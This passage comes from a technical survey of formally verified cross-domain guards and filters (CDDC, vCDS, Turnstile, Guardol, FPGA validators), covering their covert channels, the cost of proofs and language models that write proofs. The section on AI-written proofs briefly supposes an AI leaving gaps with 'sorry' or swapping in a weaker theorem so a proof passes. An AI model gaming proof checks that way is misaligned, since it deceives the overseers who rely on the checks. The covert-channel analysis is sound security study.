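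The theorem also depends on how people use the device. Sison assumes that users type secrets only while the screen indicates High and never encode secrets in mouse movements. In a study of the CDDC summarised by the research archive CPS-VO, 19 of 21 participants behaved securely, even when that took more effort. Nobody tried to deceive them, however, so the study doesn't show how users would respond to a fake login window on the Low computer.

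Sison's treatment of the compositor may hide a covert channel. The model classifies everything the Switch learns from the compositor as Low, including which computer's window is under the pointer. On the device, that depends partly on the window positions that the High computer sends. Malicious software on the High computer could put a window over a Low window to signal a 1 and move it away to signal a 0. While the user moved the mouse over that spot, the Low computer would receive mouse events only for the 0s. The device may restrict this in some other way, but the proof does not rule it out.

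Murray's diagram of the software leaves out administration, configuration and the control of keyboard lights. A computer tells its keyboard when to turn on the Caps Lock light, so controlling the lights carries data from the networks back into the CDDC. COVERN also did not support declassification, the deliberate release of secret data to a lower level, so it could not verify cut-and-paste from High to Low. Murray then presented a method that supports declassification, and listed redoing the CDDC proof with it as future work.

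Finally, the theorem doesn't establish that the switch works. In Sison's printed listing of how the Switch queries the Overlay driver, the Switch sets a variable to 0 and then reaches a loop that runs only while the variable is not 0, so it would skip the loop and never collect the answer. This may be a misprint, but the proof would not rule out such a mistake, because all the data involved is Low.

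### Trial and commercial plans

Computerworld reports that Australia's Department of Defence trialled the CDDC and that Data61 planned to commercialise it, but gives no results from the trial. Trustworthy Systems' *Cross Domain Desktop Compositor* records two national industry awards in August 2017. The European Patent Office's *Cross Domain Desktop Compositor* (2021) shows a European patent dated 4 August 2021. It is unclear whether anyone has sold the device or whether a government has approved it for classified networks.

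### The design of vCDS

Daughety and colleagues designed vCDS for remote data centres, where the data's owner may not control the building. They assume that attackers may include insiders and may physically attack the computer's memory. vCDS aims to protect only confidentiality.

Their prototype is a network sensor that uses classified information about cyberattacks to inspect unclassified traffic. It must block malicious packets without revealing what it looks for. It has four layers:

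| Layer | What vCDS uses | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | AMD EPYC | Encrypts memory, with a different key for each virtual machine |
| Kernel | seL4 | Keeps the components apart |
| Framework | CAmkES | Builds an seL4 system from a description of its components and connections |
| Components | Two Linux virtual machines and a guard | Carry and inspect the traffic |

AMD's encryption provides a trusted execution environment, an area of the computer that the hardware protects from other software and some physical attacks. An attacker who reads the memory chips or controls another virtual machine should see only encrypted data.

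Traffic arrives in the Low virtual machine, which writes it to a region of memory that High can read but not write. High inspects the traffic with Snort, an open-source program for detecting and blocking attacks, and passes it to the guard. The guard writes approved traffic to another region, which is read-only for Low. High also has its own network card and a two-way link to a classified management network, which sends High new attack signatures and receives its alerts.

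Daughety and colleagues call these one-way memory regions data diodes. They are one-way because of memory permissions that seL4 sets and the processor enforces, not because of a physical link. A configuration mistake or processor flaw could therefore let data flow the wrong way.

The guard makes two checks. Its "integrity guard" uses Blake3, a hash function that computes a short fingerprint of data, to check that High has not altered a packet. Its "disposition guard" then accepts or rejects the packet based on properties such as source address and port.

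These checks stop High from adding secrets to a packet, but High still controls which packets it returns. Malicious software in High could return a packet to signal a 1 and withhold it to signal a 0. An attacker might be able to plant such software through a flaw in Snort, which processes data that attackers control. Even without malicious software, an outsider who can see which test packets get through can learn something about the classified signatures.

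### The speed tests

Daughety and colleagues measured how fast vCDS moves data from Low to High and compared it with an ordinary Linux program that uses shared memory.

| Test | vCDS | Ordinary Linux | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data becomes available to High | 327 MB/s | 404 MB/s | 19.1% |
| High also processes the data | 151 MB/s | 214 MB/s | 29.7% |

A loss of 20 to 30 percent may be acceptable for a security device. At 151 MB/s, the sensor could process about 100,000 packets of 1,500 bytes each second. If the return path were equally fast and the guard approved every packet, the covert channel created by the choice of packets could carry up to 100,000 bits per second.

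The published tests measure only speed in the upward direction. Daughety and colleagues don't report tests of the guard or attempts to break the isolation. They say vCDS pads its processing times to hide timing signals, but they don't measure how much information still leaks.

### Auditing the configuration

The vCDS paper said its authors knew of no way to verify that a CAmkES configuration is correct. *Auditing a Software-Defined Cross Domain Solution Architecture* (Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool to do this.

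The CAmkES compiler lists a system's initial kernel objects and capabilities in a language called capDL. The audit tool reads this list and draws a graph of which component may read from or write to which. It is then supposed to calculate every right that a component could acquire later and treat any right missing from the graph as a leak.

The method relies on an earlier proof that components cannot gain extra authority in an abstract model of seL4's access control. To show why the proof matters, the team added a rule, absent from seL4, that lets one component take rights from another without permission. The tool then reported that Low could both read from and write to High.

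With the correct rules, the tool found only the expected rights. Low could write to High but not read from it, and the guard could write to Low. The results also give Low a "controlled read" of the guard's output, meaning that Low may read only what has passed the guard's check. A capability can only allow or forbid reading, so the guard's own code has to enforce that condition.

A more serious weakness of the published algorithm is that the step meant to calculate future rights only copies the rights already in the graph. The algorithm then compares the graph with this copy, so the two always match. If an engineer mistakenly connected High directly to Low, the configuration would pass. Daughety and colleagues say that labels marking each component as High or Low trigger further checks, but the published algorithm never uses those labels. The experiment with the added rule suggests that the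 actual software does more than the published algorithm.

According to the paper, nobody has verified the tool itself, and some types of CAmkES connection don't appear in the capDL list, so the tool would miss them.

### The claim to be first

Daughety and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to the best of their knowledge, vCDS was the first cross-domain system built on a formally verified trusted computing base. This is wrong as a claim about systems with a verified kernel. In 2014, General Dynamics and NICTA reported cross-domain systems built on seL4, and the CDDC was using seL4 by 2017. In 2005, the NSA approved the AAMP7G, whose partitioning has a machine-checked proof, for data at several classification levels.

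If the claim means that proofs cover the whole trusted computing base, vCDS doesn't qualify either. Its security also depends on the processor, AMD's encryption, the configuration and the guard. The vCDS paper says nobody had tried to verify the system with the encryption included, yet the audit paper calls vCDS "a complete, formally verified CDS". vCDS may, however, have been the first general-purpose cross-domain design to combine seL4 with encrypted memory for use in remote data centres.

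### What the kernel's proof covers in each system

The choice of processor matters more than either team's descriptions suggest. The CDDC uses the same type of 32-bit Arm core as the Sabre Lite board, for which seL4 has its most complete proofs. The CDDC's engineers would still need to show that their board and kernel configuration match the verified ones, and to meet the proofs' restriction on direct memory access. Murray and colleagues noted that commercial separation kernels in use had the same restriction.

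vCDS uses a 64-bit x86 processor from AMD, and seL4 has no proof of integrity or information flow for that architecture. The correctness proof for x86 also excludes the kernel's support for virtual machines, which vCDS would need if it runs Linux using the processor's virtualisation features. The confidentiality theorem that Daughety and colleagues cite for seL4 therefore doesn't apply to the hardware they chose.

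| Part of the system | CDDC | vCDS |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Full proofs exist for a similar board | Proof of correct C code only, without virtual machines |
| Drivers | Models of the Input and Overlay drivers verified, but not their C code | Not verified |
| Other hardware | Video compositor and USB connections trusted | AMD's encryption and the network card trusted |
| Configuration | Relies on CAmkES | Relies on CAmkES and an unverified audit tool |
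| Application code | Model of the Switch verified, but not its C code | Guard, Linux and Snort not verified |

Daughety and colleagues cite published research on weaknesses in AMD's encryption but exclude those threats from their threat model. Encryption also does not prevent timing channels in a cache that High and Low share on the same processor. The CDDC avoids those channels between its networks because, as Trustworthy Systems points out, it keeps the networks physically separate. High and Low programs run on different computers, so they share no cache.

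## Guards with verified filters

The proofs behind the CDDC and vCDS do not cover the filter, the component that decides whether to release data. A filter is harder to specify than a kernel. A separation kernel can apply one rule for every customer, such as "High's memory must not affect Low's", but a filter needs a new rule for each kind of message, and someone has to decide what a safe message looks like. The filter also has to parse its input, working out where each field begins and ends and what value it holds. An attacker may have designed that input to make the parser fail. Hardin and Slind warn in a 2021 abstract, archived by CPS-VO, that careless message-handling code can enlarge a system's attack surface.

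In *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026) examined published flaws in commercial security gateways and found that none came from a badly written policy. In one case, two parts of a Palo Alto Networks firewall interpreted the same web address differently, which let attackers bypass the login. In another, a Cisco firewall misread certain addresses seven years after the company had patched a similar flaw in the same component. Iammongkol and colleagues call these "errors of reading, not errors of deciding". A guard is exposed to them whenever it and the receiving program can interpret the same message differently.

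### An acceptance rule for one message

Suppose a guard handles messages with three fields. The first byte gives the length of the text, from 0 to 20. The second byte is a number from 0 to 99. The text follows, in capital letters and spaces. Let m be any sequence of bytes, |m| the number of bytes in it, and m[0], m[1] and so on the bytes themselves, each from 0 to 255. Then valid(m) means that:

- |m| ≥ 2;
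- m[0] ≤ 20;
- m[1] ≤ 99;
- |m| = 2 + m[0]; and
- every byte from m[2] onwards is a capital letter or a space.

The filter either releases a message unchanged or releases nothing. It is sound if it releases only valid messages, and complete if it releases every valid message.

| Length byte | Number | What follows | Valid? | Effect of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | HELLO | Yes | The filter blocks ordinary traffic |
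| 20 | 42 | HELLO | No | The receiver may read 15 bytes of its own memory as text |
| 5 | 42 | HELLO and 15 more bytes | No | Extra data crosses behind the text |
| 5 | 200 | HELLO | No | The receiver gets a number it may not handle |
| 5 | 99 | HELLO | Yes | The filter blocks the highest permitted number |
| 0 | 42 | Nothing | Yes | The filter blocks a message with no text |

Soundness rules out the errors in the three invalid rows, and completeness rules out those in the valid rows. Each property is easy to satisfy alone, because a filter that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete. The fifth row shows a common programming mistake, writing "less than 99" instead of "at most 99". Frost (2023) points out in *Formally Stepping Into The Unverified World* that Rust, which is designed to prevent memory errors, does not catch this kind of mistake.

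Completeness also prevents a leak that refinement alone allows, in which a guard blocks valid numbers depending on the value of a secret bit. Completeness does not stop high-side software from choosing which valid messages to send. Neither property limits how long the filter takes, so a filter could satisfy both and still leak information through delays.

### Turnstile and Guardol

Rockwell Collins built its Turnstile guard around the AAMP7G, the processor whose partitioning it had already proved. *Turnstile* (Bortz, Greve and colleagues, 2007) describes a box with three small Linux computers, one each for the high, low and audit networks. These computers handle the network protocols and need less trust than the guard, because every message between networks must pass through the AAMP7G. The AAMP7G runs the high-to-low guard, the low-to-high guard, auditing and self-tests in separate partitions.

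Turnstile's rules test the labels on a message with the operators AND, OR, NOT, EQUAL and CONTAINS. For example, a rule can release a message to one destination only if its classification equals "TS" (top secret), its handling instructions contain "REL" (releasable) and its list of countries contains "AUS". The specification is an ACL2 function that evaluates a rule against a message, operator by operator. If the message lacks a label that the rule tests, the function returns "undefined", probably as a precaution. If it returned "false", NOT would turn that into "true", and the rule "classification is not TS" would release a message with no classification.

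The engineers wrote the guard in Ada but reasoned about the compiled code. A tool called vFaat uses that code to generate input for an ACL2 proof that the code implements the specification when run on a model of the processor. Hardin, Smith and Young describe that model, which covers the AAMP7G's instruction set and largely automates such proofs. This method removes the Ada compiler from the trusted computing base. The proof still needs assumptions about memory, for instance that the program's stack is large enough and doesn't overlap its code. Bortz and colleagues don't give the size of the guard code or say how much of it the finished proofs covered.

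Turnstile could pass a message of up to 1 kilobyte within 40 milliseconds and one of up to 20 kilobytes within 80. According to Hardin and Slind's *High-Performance Regular Expression Processing for Cross-Domain Systems with High Assurance Requirements* (2014), by 2014 it was accredited at Protection Level 5, the highest level in the US intelligence community's rules at the time, and was on the government's list of cross-domain products. Hardin and Slind don't say how much the code proofs contributed to the accreditation. Proving that the guard reads labels correctly also doesn't prove that the labels are right, so the guard would release a secret that malicious software on the high side had marked as releasable to Australia.

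McHale (2012), in *SecureOne high assurance program from Rockwell Collins uses tools from AdaCore*, reported that Rockwell Collins was moving Turnstile's guard software to SecureOne, a product with a commercial separation kernel. Proofs about AAMP7G instructions would not carry over to a different processor. By then the company had begun work on Guardol, a language for writing guards that could run on many platforms. Gacek, Hardin and colleagues (2011), in *Guardol*, describe it as roughly Ada combined with ML, a functional language well suited to tree-shaped data. Such data matters because messages in formats like XML can contain parts nested to any depth, according to the University of Minnesota's *Guardol* page.

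A Guardol programmer writes the guard and the properties it should have in the same file. The toolchain generates Ada code from the guard. Separately, the theorem prover HOL4 derives a mathematical function from the program and proves that the program computes it. Automatic solvers then try to prove the stated properties. Hardin's *The Guardol Language and Verification System* says that this method settles difficult properties without human help.

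Gacek and colleagues' slides include an example guard that walks through a tree of text messages and calls an outside program to search each one for forbidden words. Guardol can prove that the guard checks every message, but a programmer has to supply the word search and the input and output code in Ada, and the proof assumes that this code works. Even a correct search misses any spelling that is not on its list.

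Rockwell Collins later added regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings, because a customer wanted to specify the exact form of the data allowed across. To match a message, the program reads one character at a time and works out what pattern the rest of the message must match. In the example format, once the filter has read a length of 5, the rest must be a byte of at most 99 followed by five capitals or spaces. A compiler can calculate all the remaining patterns in advance, 44 in the example, and treat each as a state of a machine that only looks up its next state in a table.

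The team proved in HOL4 that a slow version of the matcher accepts a string if and only if it belongs to the pattern's language. In 2014 the fast table-based code still relied on a pencil-and-paper argument by Janusz Brzozowski, who published the method in 1964. Hardin and Slind (2015) reported a formal proof for that step in *Achieving High Speed and High Assurance in a Hardware-Based Cross-Domain System*.

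The pattern itself can be too loose. The 2014 demonstration filtered system-log messages going from low to high, and its pattern accepted any characters except a line break before the structured part. The theorem guarantees that the filter follows the pattern, so the filter is guaranteed to accept any such characters an attacker puts there.

### The Block Access Controller

Galois' Block Access Controller controls access to shared storage such as a disk. According to Galois' *BAC (Block Access Controller)*, a client may read blocks at its own level or below, but write only at its own level. A low client can therefore leave a file for a high client to read, but a high client cannot write anything that a low one could read. Galois compares the device to a software data diode.

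The controller has fewer than 800 lines of C, generated from the formal model that Galois used for the proofs. The proofs show that only the intended flows are possible and that the program can never reach an error state. Galois used the controller in a product called the Trusted Services Engine and to stream data between security domains. Galois doesn't name the theorem prover. It also doesn't report a proof that the generator translates the model correctly, so the generator may be part of the trusted computing base.

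The code can be this short because the controller doesn't inspect the blocks' contents. Its theorem is closer to a separation kernel's than to a filter's. The controller suits upward transfer because it never has to check whether high data is safe to release.

### Filters for seL4 systems

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded a more complete chain of proofs in its Cyber-Assured Systems Engineering programme (CASE). In *Synthesis of Verified Architectural Components for Critical Systems*, Hardin, Slind and colleagues added a filter to a drone's control software, on the channel from the radio software to the flight planner. seL4 can keep the radio software out of the planner's memory, but it can't stop a compromised radio from sending the planner a malformed message over that permitted channel.

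In their example, a message holds a latitude from −90 to 90, a longitude from −180 to 180 and an altitude from 0 to 15,000. The tools turn these ranges into a regular expression R and prove that for every record r,

wf(r) ⇔ encode(r) ∈ L(R)

where wf(r) means that all three numbers are in range, encode turns the record into bytes, and L(R) is the set of byte strings that match R. A further property used in such proofs is that two different records never produce the same bytes. Without it, a valid record and an invalid one could look identical to the filter.

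HOL4 then produces a filter program in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler. The safety theorem is that the filter forwards exactly the messages that match the pattern. The liveness theorem is that it keeps running and eventually handles every message, provided that seL4 gives it what it needs. This is the strongest result among these filters because the compiler's proofs extend both theorems to the binary.

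Some practical gaps remain. C code carries messages into and out of the filter. The normal build runs the CakeML compiler outside the theorem prover because running it inside takes hours. The published listing treats a zero byte as the end of a message. This works for text, but in the example format the filter would cut off and reject any message whose number was 0. Engineers would need a different input routine to keep completeness for such a format.

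Regular expressions also handle some formats badly. Hardin and colleagues exclude JSON and XML, whose nesting has no fixed limit, and formats in which one field determines what is valid in another, as the length byte does in the example. A regular expression can describe the example format by listing all 21 possible lengths, but with a two-byte length field and text of up to 65,535 characters, the machine would need about 131,000 states.

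Iammongkol and colleagues avoid some of this with EverParse, a tool that generates verified parsers and lets a condition on one field refer to earlier ones. Their gate decides whether to accept web requests. It puts each request in a 75-byte block with the user's role and permissions and eight rules, and the verified parser accepts the block if and only if the policy allows the request. EverParse generates about 4,000 lines of C from a 245-line specification, and the solver Z3 does the proofs automatically.

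Because the rules are part of the parser's input, one proof covers every possible set of rule contents, so an administrator can change a rule without a new proof. That would be useful in a guard whose release policy changes often. The proof assumes that the C compiler works and that the login system assigned the user the right role. The gate can't match addresses with wildcards because its parser doesn't backtrack.

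### Validators in programmable hardware

A filter on an FPGA runs without an operating system and can inspect data as it arrives. Hardin and Slind adapted Guardol to generate VHDL, a language for describing circuits. Their regular-expression filter reads one byte per clock tick, with one extra tick for every eight bytes. At 167 million ticks per second, it processes about 1.2 gigabits per second, a rate that matched simulations. Ada code runs one step after another, whereas parts of a circuit run at the same time, so the translation has to change more than notation. Hardin and Slind don't describe a proof that the translation is correct.

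JSON needs a more powerful parser than a plain state machine, because the parser has to remember which brackets are still open. In *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays*, Cliche, Brock and colleagues use a pushdown automaton, which is a state machine with a stack. A tool converts the JSON grammar into tables, which engineers insert into a general C++ parser, and AMD's software turns the C++ into a circuit. Supporting a different grammar requires changing only the tables. The circuit sits between two blocks of memory and copies a message from one to the other only if the message is valid JSON. A second circuit controls which processor core may read or write each block, so software on the processor can't bypass the filter.

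The parser can check about 24 megabits of JSON per second, around a fiftieth of the rate that Hardin and Slind calculated for simpler patterns. Cliche and colleagues call their design "formally verifiable", which is a weaker claim than "verified", since the path from grammar to circuit depends on the table generator, the C++ parser and AMD's software being correct. Generating a filter from a grammar does remove one source of error, because nobody has to write a separate parser for each format.

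### Deriving guard rules from a program

In all these projects, someone writes the filter's rules by hand. DARPA's Guaranteed Architecture for Physical Systems programme (GAPS) tried to derive them from the application that sends the data. Peraton Labs' *CLOSURE Toolchain User Manual for C Language* (2022) describes one set of tools for this. A developer annotates an ordinary C program, for example to state that a variable belongs to the level "orange" but the program may share it with "purple". The tools then split the program into parts for separate computers and generate the code, message formats and guard rules that connect them.

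| Step | What checks it |
|---|---|
| The developer labels some data and functions | The developer's knowledge of the policy |
| A tool works out the remaining labels and looks for conflicts | A constraint solver |
| A function turns data with one label into data with another | An audit by the developer |
| A tool splits the program and adds communication code | A separate verifier |
| A tool writes the message formats and guard rules | Tests on an emulator |

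The solver and the verifier provide the assurance closest to proof. The solver searches for a set of labels that satisfies every constraint in a model of the program, and reports a conflict if none exists. The verifier then checks the split program, including the generated code, against the original and the annotations. Neither can check whether the developer chose the right annotations.

The third step matters most for a guard. Suppose an orange function reads a secret record and returns a summary for purple. The tools can check that only this function changes the label, but the developer has to judge whether the summary still contains the secret. The annotations can also be misleading. The manual's example of a shareable variable sets its direction to "egress" (outward), but the 2022 tools ignored that setting, so it did not enforce one-way flow.

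### Hidden information in valid messages

A sound and complete filter for the example format still lets the sender choose any valid message, and that choice can carry information. The amount has a simple upper limit. If the rule permits K different messages, one message can convey at most log₂ K bits. There are 100 possible numbers and 27 possible characters in each position of the text, so

K = 100 × (1 + 27 + 27² + … + 27²⁰) ≈ 4.4 × 10³⁰

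and log₂ K is about 101.8 bits. Malicious software on the high side could send a 256-bit encryption key in three messages, each of which the filter would correctly release. The limit counts honest information too, since the filter has no way to tell the two apart.

A guard can limit hidden data by rewriting every message into a canonical form, a single standard way of expressing each meaning. For example, a JSON object with ten named fields means the same thing whatever order they are in, but there are 3,628,800 possible orders, so the order alone can carry almost 22 bits of hidden data. Sorting the fields alphabetically removes that channel. Verifying a rewriting guard requires defining when two messages have the same meaning and proving that any two such messages produce the same output.

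In the example format, a guard could remove spaces at the start and end of the text and reduce each run of spaces to one. This would lower the limit only from 101.8 bits to about 101.7. Almost all the capacity comes from the choice of letters and numbers, which a guard cannot change without changing the message.

Tutin, writing for Glasswall, a company that sells file-cleaning software, describes a related pattern from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Software transforms a complicated file into a simpler form, and an FPGA verifies the result before it crosses. Separating these tasks is sensible because the transforming software is complex and an attacker might take it over. If the acceptance rule requires canonical form, such as by forbidding double spaces, the proof about the checker covers that requirement whatever the transforming software does.

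Shrinking the set of permitted messages has a much larger effect. If the owner replaces the free text with a choice of eight approved phrases and rounds the number to a multiple of ten, only 80 messages remain and the limit falls to 6.3 bits. Sending the key now takes at least 41 messages. However, users can no longer say anything the designers didn't foresee. CLOSURE also restricts messages somewhat, but for a different reason. It converts nested JSON into flat, fixed formats that simple hardware guards can check quickly.

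These figures cover only the content of the messages, so the owner has to control their number and timing as well.

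## The cost of proofs and attempts to automate them

Verified kernels and filters stay small partly because proofs take so much work. The original correctness proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years for fewer than 9,000 lines of C. In other projects, the proof is much longer than the code. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that CompCert, the verified C compiler, has about 6,000 lines of compiler code and 32,000 lines of proof. Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *PROMISE*, report that CertiKOS, another verified kernel, has fewer than 7,000 lines of code and nearly 200,000 lines of proof. Researchers now hope that language models can write much of the proof.

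### Where the effort goes

Engineers first have to write the specification, which means deciding what the code should do in every case. For a guard, this includes messages that are empty or have an unknown label. They then have to find the program's invariants.

Suppose a kernel has eight message buffers and keeps two counts, *used* and *free*, which start at 0 and 8. To take a buffer, it checks that *free* is above 0, then adds 1 to *used* and subtracts 1 from *free*. To return a buffer, it does the reverse. To prove that *used* never exceeds 8, the engineers have to add the invariant *used* + *free* = 8. Without it, they would have to show that every step starting with *used* ≤ 8 also ends with *used* ≤ 8. That is false if *used* is 8 and *free* is 3, because taking a buffer would raise *used* to 9. The kernel can never reach that state, but the proof doesn't exclude it without the added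 invariant. With the invariant, *used* is at most 7 whenever *free* is above 0, so taking a buffer can't raise *used* above 8.

In a large program, the invariants of one part depend on those of others. A study of seL4 and other large Isabelle proofs found that the size of a proof grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement. At that rate, ten separate components, each with a specification a tenth as long, would together need a tenth as much proof as one large component. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) applies this to LionsOS, an operating system that runs on seL4. Its designers gave each module a simple specification and rely on seL4 to keep the modules apart, so that engineers can verify them separately. The actual saving would be smaller, because someone still has to prove that the modules work together.

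### Repairing a proof after an update

Now suppose a developer lets the kernel set buffers aside for urgent messages by moving them from *free* to a new count called *reserved*. The *used* count still never exceeds 8, but *used* + *free* = 8 no longer holds. The new invariant is *used* + *free* + *reserved* = 8. The engineers must revisit every proof that relied on the old one, including proofs about functions that nobody changed.

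Adding reply capabilities, a feature for answering messages, to seL4 required about a person-year of re-verification. *QED at Large* (2020) quotes a 2013 review of seL4's history, which found that verification "creates a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel." Researchers have built tools that repair proofs automatically, but *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (2020) describes earlier tools as limited to narrow classes of change.

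Certification adds another delay because a certificate covers a particular version of a product. After an update, the vendor must repair the proof and the assessor must decide whether the rest of the evidence still applies. The NSA cited difficulties with this kind of maintenance as one reason for withdrawing the SKPP. Meanwhile, US defence policy calls for faster updates. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026) describes a purchasing policy, adopted by more than 80 defence programmes, that requires working software at least once a year. A proof repair that takes a person-year would occupy one engineer for the entire interval between deliveries, before an assessor saw the result. Security fixes are more urgent, and the owner may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version that is not yet certified.

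Shull's office is considering a five-level scale so that programmes can start with cheaper methods. The lower levels include automated descriptions of every valid input and a certificate of memory safety. Only the top level requires a specification of functional correctness with proofs of security.

### Trusting a proof that an AI wrote

A language model can invent lemmas or gloss over a step that doesn't follow. These errors matter less in formal proofs than in most of what a model writes, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

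Isabelle and Lean each check proofs with a small core program that applies the same rules whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote the proof. A bad proof wastes time, but it cannot make a false theorem pass unless the core program has a bug.

In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used AI provers on production cryptographic code written in Rust. Their tools translate the code into Lean, two provers write the proofs, and Lean's core checks each one. The proofs apply to the translated code, so users still have to trust that the translation is accurate.

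The checker must also reject incomplete proofs. Isabelle's *sorry* command, for example, lets a user leave a gap in a proof and continue working. The AI must not change the theorem either, since it could substitute a weaker one that is easier to prove.

### Language models on the seL4 proofs

Researchers use the seL4 proofs to test automated proving. They remove the human proof of a theorem, ask a model for a new one, and check the answer with Isabelle. On *Selene* (2024), an early benchmark of this kind, GPT-4 proved about 27 percent of 340 selected theorems. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) report much higher rates.

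| Work | Theorems | Model | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Selene* | 340, selected from several parts of seL4 | GPT-4 | 27.06% |
| Zhang and colleagues | All 660 in ten important files | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained on other seL4 proofs | 51.67% |
| He and colleagues | About 2,800, from all parts of seL4 | Mistral-7B, trained on other seL4 proofs, with a search program | 77.6% |

The rates are not directly comparable because the theorems and the help given to the models differed. Both 2026 groups used small models that an organisation could run on its own computers, which would suit a vendor whose code is classified.

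Zhang and colleagues' model writes a complete proof at once and can try up to 256 times. With five attempts, it proved 37 percent of the theorems. On some of the theorems that matter most for a separation kernel, it proved 101 of 233 in the main information-flow file and 13 of 46 in a file that connects the design to the C code.

The model by He and colleagues proposes one proof step at a time. A program tries to repair steps that Isabelle rejects, for instance by replacing an invented lemma name with the closest real one. Other tools look for counterexamples so that the search doesn't spend time on false goals. If the search fails, Isabelle's standard automation tool, Sledgehammer, tries to finish the most promising attempts. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3 percent of the theorems.

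The systems succeeded mostly on short proofs. The theorems that He and colleagues' system proved accounted for only 36.2 percent of the lines in the human proofs. It proved about 20 percent of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. The 341 proofs that Zhang and colleagues' model completed had 670 steps, about two each.

People had also done much of the hard work before the tests began. The seL4 team had stated each theorem correctly, found the invariants and divided the large proofs into lemmas. Zhang and colleagues gave their model the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof. On a subset of 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with this help and 24 without it. An engineer working on a new theorem would first have to find the relevant lemmas and might have to invent some.

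He and colleagues estimate that their system would save experts 71.1 percent of the effort of writing proofs. They measured this by giving it the beginning of an existing human proof and seeing whether it could finish it. The estimate leaves out the work of writing the specification and choosing lemmas. Their printed formula also weights each theorem by the share of the proof that people supplied, not the share the system saved them, so the figure is hard to interpret, and the 36.2 percent of proof lines is a safer guide.

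Larger general-purpose models may do better, but the published comparison covers only one theorem. He and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro a theorem with a three-step human proof, and both failed even after several rounds of error messages. This result is weak evidence about either model and no evidence about later ones. Ahn and colleagues instead showed models fragments of old proofs that had changed the goal in a similar way. With older models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, this raised the success rate on seL4 theorems by up to 26 percentage points over earlier methods.

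### AI agents that repair proofs

Two recent projects measured the work needed to repair proofs after code changes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes AI agents that proved properties of the compiled binary of xv6, a small teaching operating system. Even a minor edit to the source moves code to new addresses in the binary, which affects every proof that mentions an address. The agents updated the proofs 26 times. For the 25 updates with surviving records, the medians were 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts from a person.

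The slowest update took 12.2 hours because a developer had added a check to the C code, so the specification had to change as well as the addresses. This is much less than the person-year that seL4's reply capabilities required, but most of the xv6 changes were mechanical, whereas reply capabilities were a new feature. The results are therefore more encouraging for routine patches than for new functions.

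*VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) reports a smaller experiment, with twelve updates to Python components and two trials of each update per method. Agents that could reuse the old proof succeeded in 14 of 24 trials, and agents that started from scratch succeeded in 10. The whole difference came from one component, where reuse succeeded in all four trials and starting from scratch in none, so the paper claims no general advantage for reuse. Ten of the trials with reuse still ended without a complete new proof, so a vendor could not yet count on agents to have a proof ready for each release.

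### HighVoltage

HighVoltage tests whether AI can verify deployed code that was not written with a proof in mind. Galois' *High Voltage* describes it as a joint project with Math, Inc., which develops AI for formal mathematics. RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology conceived and funded the project. The target is about 1,200 lines of C in the Linux kernel that carry out the WireGuard handshake, in which two computers authenticate each other and agree on encryption keys before opening a private connection.

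The two companies attempt the same task with different tools. Galois uses the Verified Software Toolchain, an established set of tools for proving C programs correct in the theorem prover Rocq (formerly Coq). Math, Inc. uses Lean, whose tools for C are less mature, and plans to improve them as it works. The aim is to reduce person-years of work to days or weeks. At the $362 per line estimated for seL4's correctness proof, 1,200 lines would cost about $430,000.

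Galois names two acceptable outcomes. One is a machine-checked proof that the code follows its protocol specification and is memory safe, meaning it never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The other is a detailed account of where the tools or the AI fell short. Galois calls this "win-win", but only the first would show that AI can produce such a proof. The project page gave no result in late August 2026, and none appears to have come out elsewhere.

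A successful proof would still cover only a small part of the Linux kernel. The rest shares the same memory, so a flaw in an unrelated driver could let an attacker overwrite the keys that the verified code produced. On a separation kernel, an engineer could put the handshake code in its own partition, which would rule out that attack if the kernel's assumptions hold.

Inc. Russia reports that a university researcher and her colleagues built an AI tool that verified the Signal messenger's protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had previously taken three specialists five months. This suggests that large savings are possible, but a protocol is much simpler than C code inside an operating system, so HighVoltage is the more relevant test for a guard or a kernel.

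### Specifications that an AI wrote

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but not that the theorem states what the owner wanted. For example, the number guard should release only 0 to 9, but an AI might omit the lower limit and write the specification "every released number is at most 9". The faulty code that lets −1 through satisfies this specification, so the checker would correctly accept a proof that it does.

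A lemma that an AI invents during a proof is less dangerous. If the lemma is false, the checker rejects its proof, and if it is true but useless, the main proof fails. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* divides the work accordingly. AI agents write the proofs and the intermediate properties, while people concentrate on reviewing the formal version of the published standards and the main properties of the code.

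Verified software can have errors in its specification even when no AI is involved. Symbolic Software (2026) reported an error in the formal specification of libcrux, a verified cryptographic library. The specification used the wrong rounding constant for one step in ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on encryption keys. Symbolic Software is in a dispute with the library's maintainers, but anyone can check the claim by comparing the formula with the published standard.

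Even a correct specification may not match the program that runs. Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype for proving which language model produced a reply, exists as a paper, a formal protocol in Lean and working code. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic doesn't promise that all three agree, so someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand.

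June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proofs and now run the company Proofcraft, warned in comments reported by Inc. Russia that specifications automated with AI can give developers a false sense of security. The risk is greater for a guard than for cryptography because a reviewer can compare a cryptographic specification with a public standard, but usually only the data's owner can judge whether a release rule permits too much.

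## Two published designs for protecting model weights

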